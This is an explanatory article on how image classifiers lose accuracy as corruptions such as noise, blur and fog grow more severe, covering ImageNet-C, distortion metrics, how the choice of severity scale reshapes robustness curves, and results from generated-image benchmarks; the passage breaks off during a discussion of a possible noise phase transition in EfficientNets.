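# How image classifiers respond to increasing corruption severity, and how to read robustness curves

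## Corruption, severity and the robustness curve

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a digital picture to one class from a fixed list, such as tree frog, school bus or diseased potato leaf. Developers usually report its accuracy on clean photographs, but cameras in daily use produce worse ones. Low light adds noise, camera movement blurs the scene, fog hides detail and heavy compression leaves blocky artefacts. A *corruption* is an ordinary degradation of this kind, as opposed to one designed to fool the classifier. Its *severity* is how strongly it affects the image.

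A *robustness curve* plots a classifier's accuracy against the severity of one corruption. As severity increases, accuracy often stays high at first and then falls steeply, though sometimes the decline is gradual. Accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict the rest of the curve. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a robustness test built on handwritten Tamil characters, the networks ConvNeXt and RegNet classify 97.82% and 97.73% of clean images correctly. Under the same Gaussian noise, ConvNeXt still classifies 97.81% correctly, but RegNet classifies only 68.35% correctly.

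### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier receives a photograph as a block of numbers. The images that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes for testing robustness to corruption are 224 pixels high and 224 wide, with three colour channels. Each image therefore consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 (dark) and 255 (full intensity), and has one class label.

From these numbers the network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive values that sum to 1:

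$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is its *confidence*. The formula does not guarantee that a prediction with a confidence of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of test images for which the predicted class matches the label, and top-1 error is the remainder.

Accuracy does not measure confidence. If the score of the correct class falls from 0.98 to 0.40, the image still counts as correct as long as every other class scores lower. The scores can therefore change considerably even where a robustness curve is flat.

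### One photograph under increasing noise

A *corruption function* degrades an image without changing its size or label. To add Gaussian noise, Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1, add to each value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0, clip the results to the same range, and convert them back to 8-bit values. The standard deviation of the random numbers sets the severity. ImageNet-C, the usual test of robustness to corruption, has five numbered *severity levels*, which for Gaussian noise correspond to standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38.

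Other corruption functions vary different parameters with severity. In the copy of the ImageNet-C code that ships with YAMLE, a machine-learning library, defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc whose radius grows from 3 pixels at level 1 to 10 at level 5. The contrast function shrinks each pixel's distance from the image's mean colour to 40% of the original at level 1 and 5% at level 5.

Suppose the photograph shows a tree frog. The noise columns below follow from the ImageNet-C settings; the classifier's answers are invented for illustration.

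| Severity level | Standard deviation (0–1 scale) | The same on the 0–255 scale | Top class and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | 0 | tree frog, 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | tree frog, 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | tree frog, 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | tree frog, 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | chameleon, 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | jigsaw puzzle, 0.52 |

At level 1, a mid-grey value of 0.50 usually ends up between 0.42 and 0.58, and the frog looks grainy. At level 5, about a fifth of mid-grey values are clipped to 0 or 1. Cohen and Gilmore extend the scale to a noise standard deviation of 1.2, where about two thirds of mid-grey values are clipped and the frog is barely visible.

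The frog's *failure point* is the lowest severity at which the classifier first gets the image wrong. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, give the formal definition. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its true class and $c_s$ for a corruption applied at severity $s$. Then, in this notation, the failure point is

$$s^* = \min\{\, s : f(c_s(x)) \neq y \,\}$$

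In the table, the first error comes at level 4. Five levels are too coarse to locate it precisely, and a finer scale could show it earlier, most likely at a strength between 0.18 and 0.26. It also depends on the random draw, since a different noise pattern might change the classifier's answer at a slightly lower or higher strength. Cohen and Gilmore remove that ambiguity for a different kind of noise, a gradual blend of the image with random pixels, by reusing one pattern at every strength.

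One photograph does not make a curve. To measure a single point, a tester fixes one corruption and one severity, applies the corruption function to every image in the test set, runs the classifier and counts the correct answers. The result estimates

$$A_c(s) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c_s(x)) = y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the test images come. Repeating this at other severities gives the rest of the curve. The number of images limits the precision: near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 images and 1.3 with the 1,500 that Cohen and Gilmore use. So a wiggle of one point in a small test means very little.

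The shape of the curve depends on where individual images fail. If no image ever recovered after its first error, accuracy at severity $s$ would equal the share of images whose failure point lies above $s$. Some images do recover, so accuracy is at least that share. The curve drops steeply where many images fail at nearly the same severity. Dünkel and colleagues plotted failure points for pictures from an image generator with an adjustable strength setting. As they added more snow, the number of failures rose gradually. When they made the pictures more cartoonish, which is a change of style and not a corruption in the sense used here, most failure points clustered around one setting.

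### Average case and worst case

"Robustness" has a second, quite different meaning in machine learning. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two side by side. *Corruption robustness* is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is a set of corruption functions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The inner probability is one point on a robustness curve, and the expectation averages these points over corruptions and severities. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition but also requires that the training data contain none of the corruptions in $C$.

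*Adversarial robustness* is a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

The change $\delta$ is an image-sized array of small numbers, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and the budget $b$ keeps it small. Among all changes within the budget, the minimum picks the one that hurts this particular classifier most. (As printed, the formula uses a single $\delta$ for all images. Attackers normally compute a new one for each image, which moves the minimum inside the probability.)

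Corruptions such as fog occur independently of the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for changes that make that particular classifier fail. A classifier can score well under heavy random noise and still fail on a tiny change computed to fool it, so a good robustness curve is not evidence that the classifier is safe from attack. A successful attack also doesn't show how often the classifier will fail in fog.

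### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure classifiers' average-case performance on corrupted images. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
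| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured windows, camera movement |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, local stretching, upsampling, compression |

Fifteen corruption types at five severity levels each make 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich added variation within a level where possible, so each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. They describe severity as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". The levels are unevenly spaced, and two corruptions at the same level are not necessarily equally difficult. Many papers report only the mean corruption error (mCE), which combines all 75 results into one number.

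Under the protocol's central rule, developers may train on ImageNet and on other data but should not train on the test's own corruptions, because the result would then overstate how well the classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. An earlier paper, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), shows how much performance can differ between distortions used in training and other distortions. Networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. Yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

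That rule has become hard to keep. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A classifier trained on such a collection has already seen most of the test's corruptions. This hardly affects ImageNet-C as a measure of accuracy in fog, but it makes a good result much weaker evidence that the classifier will also cope with some new degradation. ImageNet-C is still the common reference. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (November 2026) calibrated six new simulated sensor faults against its severity levels.

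### The shapes a curve can take

Measuring accuracy at only one corruption severity doesn't determine the shape of the robustness curve. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models before and after adding Gaussian noise. One small model's accuracy fell from 78.42% to 30.50%, and a larger one's from 85.80% to 73.50%. These two points per model are enough to rank the models, but not to tell whether accuracy declined at a constant rate, dropped abruptly or curved down gradually as the noise increased.

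With more points, we can distinguish three shapes. In a *proportional decline*, each step of severity lowers accuracy by about the same amount. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for recognising plant diseases, may show this shape. The network's accuracy is 99.57% on clean images. On brightened images, it is 90.21% at level 1 and 23.85% at level 5, and the reported average implies about 56% across the three levels between. A straight line from level 1 to level 5 would average 57% across those levels, but an S-shaped curve could have the same average, so the match is only suggestive.

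Under additive noise, the same network's accuracy plateaus and then drops steeply. It fell by less than 3 percentage points over the first two levels, to 97.11%, then by about 30 points at level 3, to 67.33%. By level 5 it was 20.16%. Dünkel and colleagues found a plateau on a finer scale, with generated snow, rain and fog. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used network, stayed around 95% up to a setting of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0.

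The remaining shape is an *early loss that levels off*. The mildest setting causes much of the drop in accuracy, and later settings cause less because fewer correct answers remain to be lost. A tester can produce a similar curve by starting at too high a severity. If the AgroVisNet noise test had begun at level 3, its curve would have opened with a loss of 32 points and then lost about 24 per step. The choice of levels can also smooth a curve. Li and colleagues chose the strengths of their own distortions so that accuracy would decline gradually from near-perfect to chance.

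A robustness curve cannot keep falling in a straight line indefinitely, because accuracy has a floor. Once the image holds nothing but noise, the classifier's answer no longer depends on what the photograph showed. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 sorting images into 16 classes almost always answered "bottle" under strong uniform noise. If the test set has the same number of images in each class, a constant answer is right one time in 16, or 6.25%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chance accuracy is 0.1%.

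The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. If it lost 15 percentage points per severity level, it would be close to chance at level 5, and the decline would then have to slow because accuracy can't fall below zero. When the endpoint is fixed, a long plateau makes the later fall steeper. If the same classifier lost nothing over the first three levels but was at chance by level 5, it would have to lose 38 points per level over the last two.

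Some corruptions don't reduce accuracy to the floor, even at the highest severity. Shot noise grows with the brightness of a pixel and leaves black pixels black, and Cohen and Gilmore note that a bright object on a black background stays recognisable even at the top of their scale. Other corruptions, at their highest severity, may make images impossible for anyone to recognise. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object, and an error on such an image can hardly be attributed to the classifier.

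Because accuracy has a floor, a robustness curve must bend somewhere. The floor doesn't explain why accuracy drops steeply at one severity and not at another, or why two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can differ in accuracy under the same noise. Anyone deciding whether a classifier may be used in fog or at dusk also needs to know what they can conclude from a curve about untested images.

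## What a step in severity measures

The vertical axis of a robustness curve shows how often the classifier is correct, so two testers who run the same classifier on the same images will agree on it. They may still choose different measures of severity for the horizontal axis. For ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, one tester might plot accuracy against the level number and the other against the standard deviation σ of the noise, and the two curves may have different shapes.

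Suppose a hypothetical classifier's accuracy, in percent, is exactly 80 − 150σ, where σ is the noise level. Its accuracy plotted against σ is a straight line, and each 0.01 increase in σ lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

| Level | σ | Accuracy (%) | Loss since the previous level | Loss per 0.01 of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 68 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.12 | 62 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 53 | 9 | 1.5 |
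| 4 | 0.26 | 41 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 23 | 18 | 1.5 |

Plotted against severity level, the same numbers form a curve that steepens as it falls. It steepens only because the spacing between levels grows from 0.04 in σ at the start to 0.12 at the end, but someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the classifier starts to fail around level 4. Conversely, a classifier that lost 11.25 points at every level would appear to decline steadily on this plot, even though its loss per 0.01 of σ would shrink from 2.8 points at first to 0.9 at the end.

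Each level's σ is 1.44 to 1.5 times the previous level's, so the levels form an approximately logarithmic scale of noise. Clean images have a σ of zero, which can't be placed on a logarithmic scale. Plotting them as "level 0" therefore adds a different kind of step. Here the classifier loses 12 points over that step, twice as many as over the next one.

### Parameters and labels

A corruption function's native parameter is the number it takes as input, such as σ for noise or a radius for defocus blur. Anyone who knows its value can reproduce the test. But a radius can't be compared with a σ, and even the same value of one parameter can have different effects at different image sizes. A blur 10 pixels long covers about 4% of the width of a 224-pixel image and 0.25% of a 4,000-pixel one. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for missing people in aerial photographs, therefore specifies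 blur lengths per 1,000 pixels of the longer image side.

Verbal labels are even less precise. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.10 would fall between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, calls that strength "high". *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls it "mild", presumably on the same pixel scale, and uses values of σ up to 0.5.

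### Measuring the distortion

Severity levels should at least be in the right order. *AegisBench* checks this by assigning each corruption an image statistic, whose average over 20 fixed test images must move in one direction from level 1 to level 3. Eight of its nine corruptions pass directly. The check doesn't measure how much stronger one level is than another.

For that, a tester needs the *distortion strength*, the measured difference between the clean and the corrupted image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures it with three metrics at every level of 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, applied to photographs from COCO, a standard collection for testing programs that locate objects.

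*Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) compares the images pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, and MSE for the mean squared difference,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and lower values mean stronger distortion. Doubling every pixel difference lowers PSNR by about 6 dB.

*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window $x$ of the clean image and the matching window $y$ of the corrupted one, with means $m$, variances $v$ and covariance $v_{xy}$,

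$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2m_xm_y + k_1)(2v_{xy}+k_2)}{(m_x^2+m_y^2+k_1)(v_x+v_y+k_2)}$$

The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The score for the whole image is the average over windows, and identical images score 1. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so a higher value means stronger distortion.

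*Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and computes a weighted sum of the differences between its internal responses, so identical images score 0. The weights are fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks more like the original.

| Corruption and metric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
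| Gaussian noise, PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 − SSIM | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.067 |
| Gaussian noise, LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Elastic transform, PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Elastic transform, 1 − SSIM | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Elastic transform, LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

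Without clipping, the level 5 noise (σ = 0.38) would give a PSNR of 8.4 dB. The measured value in the noise row is 10.6 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 0.29. The difference is smaller than σ because clipping limits how much strong noise can change a pixel.

The choice of metric also affects the shape of the invented classifier's curve. The curve is about four times as steep in the last interval as in the first when plotted against PSNR or LPIPS, but it is nearly straight when plotted against 1 − SSIM.

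The severity levels of the elastic transform, which stretches and shifts parts of the image, are out of order. Level 3 is milder than level 2 on all three metrics, and even level 5 is milder than level 1. Becker and colleagues point out that some lower levels displace the image more than higher ones. Because PSNR compares pixels at the same position, a shift counts as heavy distortion even when the object is intact, so the metrics may exaggerate the reversal. Still, if a classifier's accuracy rose between levels 2 and 3, the ordering of the levels would be the first explanation to consider.

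Becker and colleagues also found that the same severity level can differ in strength between programs. They compared the Gaussian blur in the ImageNet-C code with the one used by ARNIQA, a program that rates image quality. ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the image unchanged, and its level 3 (27.4 dB, LPIPS 0.161) is about as strong as ImageNet-C's level 1 (27.5 dB, LPIPS 0.171). ImageNet-C's blur is meant as a stress test, while ARNIQA's is meant to cover differences in quality that people notice.

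*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports a similar gap. It measures distortion as the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the clean and corrupted images. At level 5, the average distance is 99.3 for ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and 58.8 for the paper's own version. For Gaussian blur, the distances are 79.8 and 25.6.

Values of the same metric aren't always comparable between papers. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* gives SSIM values of 0.58 to 0.17 for ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, which makes 1 − SSIM between 12 and 42 times as large as in the table above. The PSNR values differ by only 2 to 3 dB, so the large difference in SSIM probably comes from how the two programs compute it. It is safer to compare SSIM values only within one paper.

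### Equal distortion, unequal damage

Distortion strength does not measure difficulty, because two corruptions with the same PSNR can reduce a classifier's accuracy by different amounts. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* reports PSNR and accuracy for ImageNet classifiers that first score an image on human-readable concepts and then choose a class from those scores. One of them, DCBM, classifies 70% of clean images correctly.

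| Corruption and level | PSNR (dB) | DCBM's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, 5 | 24.7 | 24 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 24.5 | 54 |
| Fog, 1 | 14.4 | 56 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 13.4 | 5 |
| Patch masking, 5 | 11.8 | 47 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 5 | 11.4 | 18 |

Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves many outlines in place, while a mask hides one region completely and leaves the rest untouched. PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel differences, not their arrangement. The last two rows are especially informative because the researchers tuned both corruptions to reach similar PSNR values at each level. Becker and colleagues therefore call their measurements descriptive rather than predictive.

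How severe a corruption looks is also an unreliable guide to how much it lowers accuracy. Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text, on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Low-severity glass blur, which makes the picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 8.1 percentage points. High-severity brightness reduction, which leaves the picture at a tenth of its brightness, lowered it by 1.6 points.

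These models answered about 41% of the questions correctly with no picture, so the size of their losses won't carry over to a plain image classifier. The brightness figure is also uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by model family gives the three Qwen models a loss of 4.0 points, which is hard to reconcile with the average. But those models lost 7.0 points under mild glass blur, so mild glass blur still caused the larger loss.

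Glass blur became less harmful as its severity rose. The InternVL models lost 9.8 points at the low setting, 8.3 at the middle one and 7.1 at the high one. Across all corruptions with three settings, 30.2% of the sequences on MMBench contained at least one such reversal. That share probably overstates the problem, because most low-severity corruptions lowered scores by a point or less, and with 869 questions, a few answers can reverse such a small difference.

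### What survives a change of scale

The invented noise curve is one case of a general fact. Let $A(s)$ be accuracy at severity $s$, and suppose that it is continuous and strictly falling from $s=0$ to the end of the tested range, $s=S$. Define a new severity

$$t(s) = \frac{A(0)-A(s)}{A(0)-A(S)}$$

This is the share of the total loss that has occurred by severity $s$. As $s$ grows, $t$ grows with it, from 0 to 1, so the new scale keeps all conditions in their old order. Solving for accuracy gives

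$$A = A(0) - \big(A(0)-A(S)\big)\,t$$

which is a straight line. A tester can also give the curve any other continuous, strictly falling shape $B$ with the same endpoints, by moving each severity $s$ to the point $t$ where $B(t)=A(s)$. That includes a long, almost flat stretch followed by a cliff.

Measured curves bend in the same way. DCBM's accuracy under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise changes as follows between neighbouring levels:

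| Interval | Accuracy (%) | Loss per level | Loss per 0.01 of σ | Loss per dB of PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 54 to 45 | 9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 45 to 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 30 to 15 | 15 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Level 4 to 5 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Accuracy falls fairly steadily at first when plotted against σ, then more slowly as it approaches zero. It is equally correct to say that the decline is twice as steep in the third interval as in the first when accuracy is plotted against PSNR.

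Some claims about a curve therefore depend on the scale and others don't.

| Claim | Survives rescaling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy jumps, with no values in between | yes | stretching the axis can't fill the gap |
| Accuracy recovers at a higher severity | yes | the conditions keep their order |
| One classifier beats another in a given condition | yes | the images and answers are the same |
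| Accuracy crosses 60% in a given condition | yes | only the number attached to the condition changes |
| Accuracy falls by so many points per step | no | the step changes |
| The area under the curve is so large | no | stretched parts of the axis count for more |
| The decline is abrupt, gradual or accelerating | no | all three words compare slopes |

True jumps are rarer than plots suggest. Under Gaussian noise, the probability of a correct answer can't jump at any positive σ, because a small change in σ only slightly changes how likely each noisy version of an image is. Calling a change "abrupt" can then only mean that it is steep on some particular scale. JPEG quality settings and whole-pixel block sizes, by contrast, come in discrete steps, so there may be nothing to measure between two neighbouring settings.

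The area under a robustness curve depends on how the severity levels are spaced, and so do the many scores that average over levels, such as the mCE. The invented classifier averages 49.4% over the five levels, but 45.5% if the tester spaces σ evenly between 0.08 and 0.38. A second classifier that scored 47.5% everywhere would rank below it on the original levels but above it on the evenly spaced ones. An average weighted by how often each condition occurs in use does not depend on the spacing. If a stretch of the axis becomes twice as long, the same share of real images is spread over it, so its total weight in the average stays the same.

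Comparisons between classifiers depend less on the choice of severity scale than descriptions of a single curve do. Rescaling severity to make one classifier's curve straight usually doesn't straighten another's. A tester can leave severity out and plot one classifier's accuracy against another's under the same conditions.

### Choosing a scale

| Scale | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Native parameter, such as σ | repeating a test exactly; finding a failure point closely | no meaning across corruptions, and sometimes across image sizes |
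| Physical unit, such as visibility in metres | deciding when a classifier may operate | needs a calibrated link between real conditions and test images |
| Image-quality metric, such as PSNR | checking the order and spacing of a ladder; comparing software | doesn't measure how hard the image is to classify |
| Human recognition | judging whether the object is still identifiable | needs observers, and the result depends on how long they look and what they choose from |

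Quality metrics can place different corruptions on a single scale. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) does this for ImageNet-C. It adds Gaussian noise at 40 strengths to clean images, then matches each corruption and level to the noise strength with the nearest metric value, so that fog at level 3, for example, has an "equivalent σ". This is useful for describing a test set, but the DCBM results show that equal distortion by a metric such as PSNR need not mean equal accuracy.

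PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all require the clean original, which a camera in the field doesn't have. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) compared four metrics that don't need the original with the accuracy of three networks over all 75 ImageNet-C settings. The rank correlations lay between 0.01 and 0.43, where 1 would mean that the metric and accuracy rank the settings identically. Developers usually calibrate such metrics to human ratings of picture quality, which people can give without identifying anything in the picture.

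Drenkow and Unberath then scored each image by the highest class probability from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. The correlations rose to between 0.94 and 0.96. But this score measures how hard an image is for a neural network, so a fall in other networks' accuracy as images get harder on this scale is to be expected. The score would be a poor choice for showing that a decline is smooth.

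Human recognition tests show only whether an error can be blamed on the classifier, which it can if nearly everyone still names the object correctly. Quality ratings can't replace these tests.

Physical units are the most useful for deployment and the hardest to obtain. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of systems that count people in crowds, partly provides them. It sets low light by an exposure multiplier and video compression by the encoder's quality setting, and it adjusts artificial rain and snow to match photographs of real bad weather. Its three levels still don't represent equal difficulty across corruptions. ImageNet-C is further from physical units. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that it creates fog with an algorithm that generates random cloud-like textures. The fog levels don't correspond to visibility in metres, so "reliable up to fog level 3" can't be compared with a weather report.

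Even a physical condition can have more than one natural scale. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance over which a beam of light fades to 5% of its strength. In uniform fog, an object 50 metres away keeps about 86% of its contrast when visibility is 1,000 metres, 74% at 500, 47% at 200 and 22% at 100. Reducing visibility from 1,000 metres to 500 therefore reduces contrast by 12 percentage points, while reducing it from 200 to 100 reduces contrast by 25. Fog density is inversely proportional to visibility, so a curve plotted against density would have a different shape. Visibility is the better scale for someone who relies on forecasts, because forecasts report it.

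Steepness is therefore meaningful when the classifier's use fixes the severity scale, even though a change of units can straighten any continuous decline. A camera operator, for example, can't choose how night falls or which units a sensor reports. On a scale fixed in this way, steepness determines how much accuracy is lost when conditions change slightly, and how much harm a small error in measuring those conditions can do.

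Suppose the invented classifier watches a road at dusk. The light halves every five minutes, and the camera amplifies the picture to keep its usual brightness. If the random arrival of photons causes all the noise, σ grows with the inverse square root of the light, so it doubles every ten minutes. When σ is 0.08, accuracy is 68%. Ten minutes later σ is 0.16 and accuracy is 56%, and after another ten minutes σ is 0.32 and accuracy is 32%. The accuracy curve, which is straight when plotted against σ, bends downwards when plotted against time. An operator who switches the system off ten minutes late therefore loses 12 points of accuracy during the first ten minutes, but 24 points during the next ten.

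## Where measured accuracy drops steeply and where it declines gradually

Experiments have found all three shapes of curve. Each result below includes its measurement scale, because changing the scale can turn one shape into another.

### Snow, cartoons and paintings from an image generator

Algorithms paint ImageNet-C's snow and fog over finished photographs, at only five levels. For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues had an image generator draw the weather as part of the scene, at any strength they chose. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 changes of weather or style, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the generator from a plain hen, say, towards a hen in heavy snow. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's own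 weights and $\theta_{+}$ for the extra ones, the generator draws each picture with

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{+}$$

and the multiplier $s$ is the severity scale. The extra weights act only during the last 75% of the noise-removal steps. By then the layout of the picture is largely settled, so the hen keeps roughly the same shape and pose as the snow builds up.

Six of the 14 changes are weather: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. The benchmark has 192,168 images, 32,028 at each of six settings from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on them. The table gives the accuracy of six of these classifiers, in percent, averaged over all 14 changes.

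| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| DINOv2-L | 92 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and DeiT3 are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare them with one another. All six classifiers lose at most two points up to a setting of 1.0, then lose accuracy increasingly fast. ResNet-50, for example, loses 1, 1, 4, 5 and 8 points over the five steps.

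The ranking of the classifiers also changes as severity increases. CLIP is five points less accurate than ConvNeXt-B at the lowest severity, overtakes it between severities 1.5 and 2.0, and is four points more accurate at the highest.

These averages can hide a steep drop in accuracy under any one of the 14 changes. Failures build up gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style they cluster near a setting of 1.5. The images come in steps of 0.5, so if an image is first misclassified at 1.5, the failure could have begun anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5.

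Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may begin to label the cartoon pictures "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If so, the steep drop in accuracy comes partly from overlapping labels, since a comic-style drawing of a hen arguably fits both "hen" and "comic book". A classifier without a comic-book class might not show the same drop. Counting the wrong labels near 1.5 would test this, because most of them should be "comic book" if the explanation is right.

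ConvNeXt and DeiT3 perform similarly on average but respond differently to the painting style. ConvNeXt's failures rise sharply at 1.5, while DeiT3's increase gradually on the same pictures, so the pictures alone can't explain the steepness. Rankings also change as the style gets stronger. The plain ViT does better than the other architectures on slightly painterly pictures but worse on strongly painterly ones. Dünkel and colleagues found the same kind of reordering when they applied an ordinary corruption, ImageNet-C's contrast reduction, at seven strengths.

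### What generated images can distort

At strong settings, the generator sometimes produces a picture without the intended object, such as a hen, so a classifier that no longer reports a hen is correct. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the pictures, using CLIP and DINOv2, two networks trained on other data, to compare each picture with its class name and its unaltered version. On hand-labelled pictures, the filter caught 88% of those that had lost their object and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. In a user study, about 1% of the final set still didn't show the intended object.

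Filtering affects the shape of the curve. Without any filter, ResNet-50's accuracy was much lower. A simpler filter based on CLIP alone discarded 36% of the good pictures, including many hard ones, and made the decline look too mild. The better filter may also be biased, because it removes pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 can't match to their class. This may partly explain why the curves for CLIP and DINOv2 in the table are flat.

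The scale has no known relation to real weather either. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by conditions such as weather, was more accurate on generated weather than on real weather, even at a setting of 3.0. Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs are also harder because of other problems, such as noise and poor image quality. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much real snow a setting of 2.0 corresponds to. They also warn that the generator has learned associations from its training data, so a picture with more snow may differ in other ways too.

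Some evidence suggests that the generated styles resemble real ones. Training a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions, from 27% to 38%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by two points.

### A critical noise level for EfficientNets?

Diffusion models are trained to generate images using pictures to which noise has been added step by step. In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, Seidler and Abel (2025) use this noising process, with up to 5,000 steps, to test the robustness of EfficientNet B0 to B7, eight convolutional networks with 5.3 to 66 million parameters. Accuracy drops sharply towards zero between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Seidler and Abel report that all eight networks share one critical step, 1,845.934, and that accuracy drops more sharply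 in larger networks.

One interpretation is that the fall in accuracy is a phase transition, like a heated magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. Accuracy corresponds to the magnetism and noise to the temperature. In theory, the change is abrupt only in an infinitely large system, and in a finite one it spreads over a range of temperatures that narrows as a power of the system's size.

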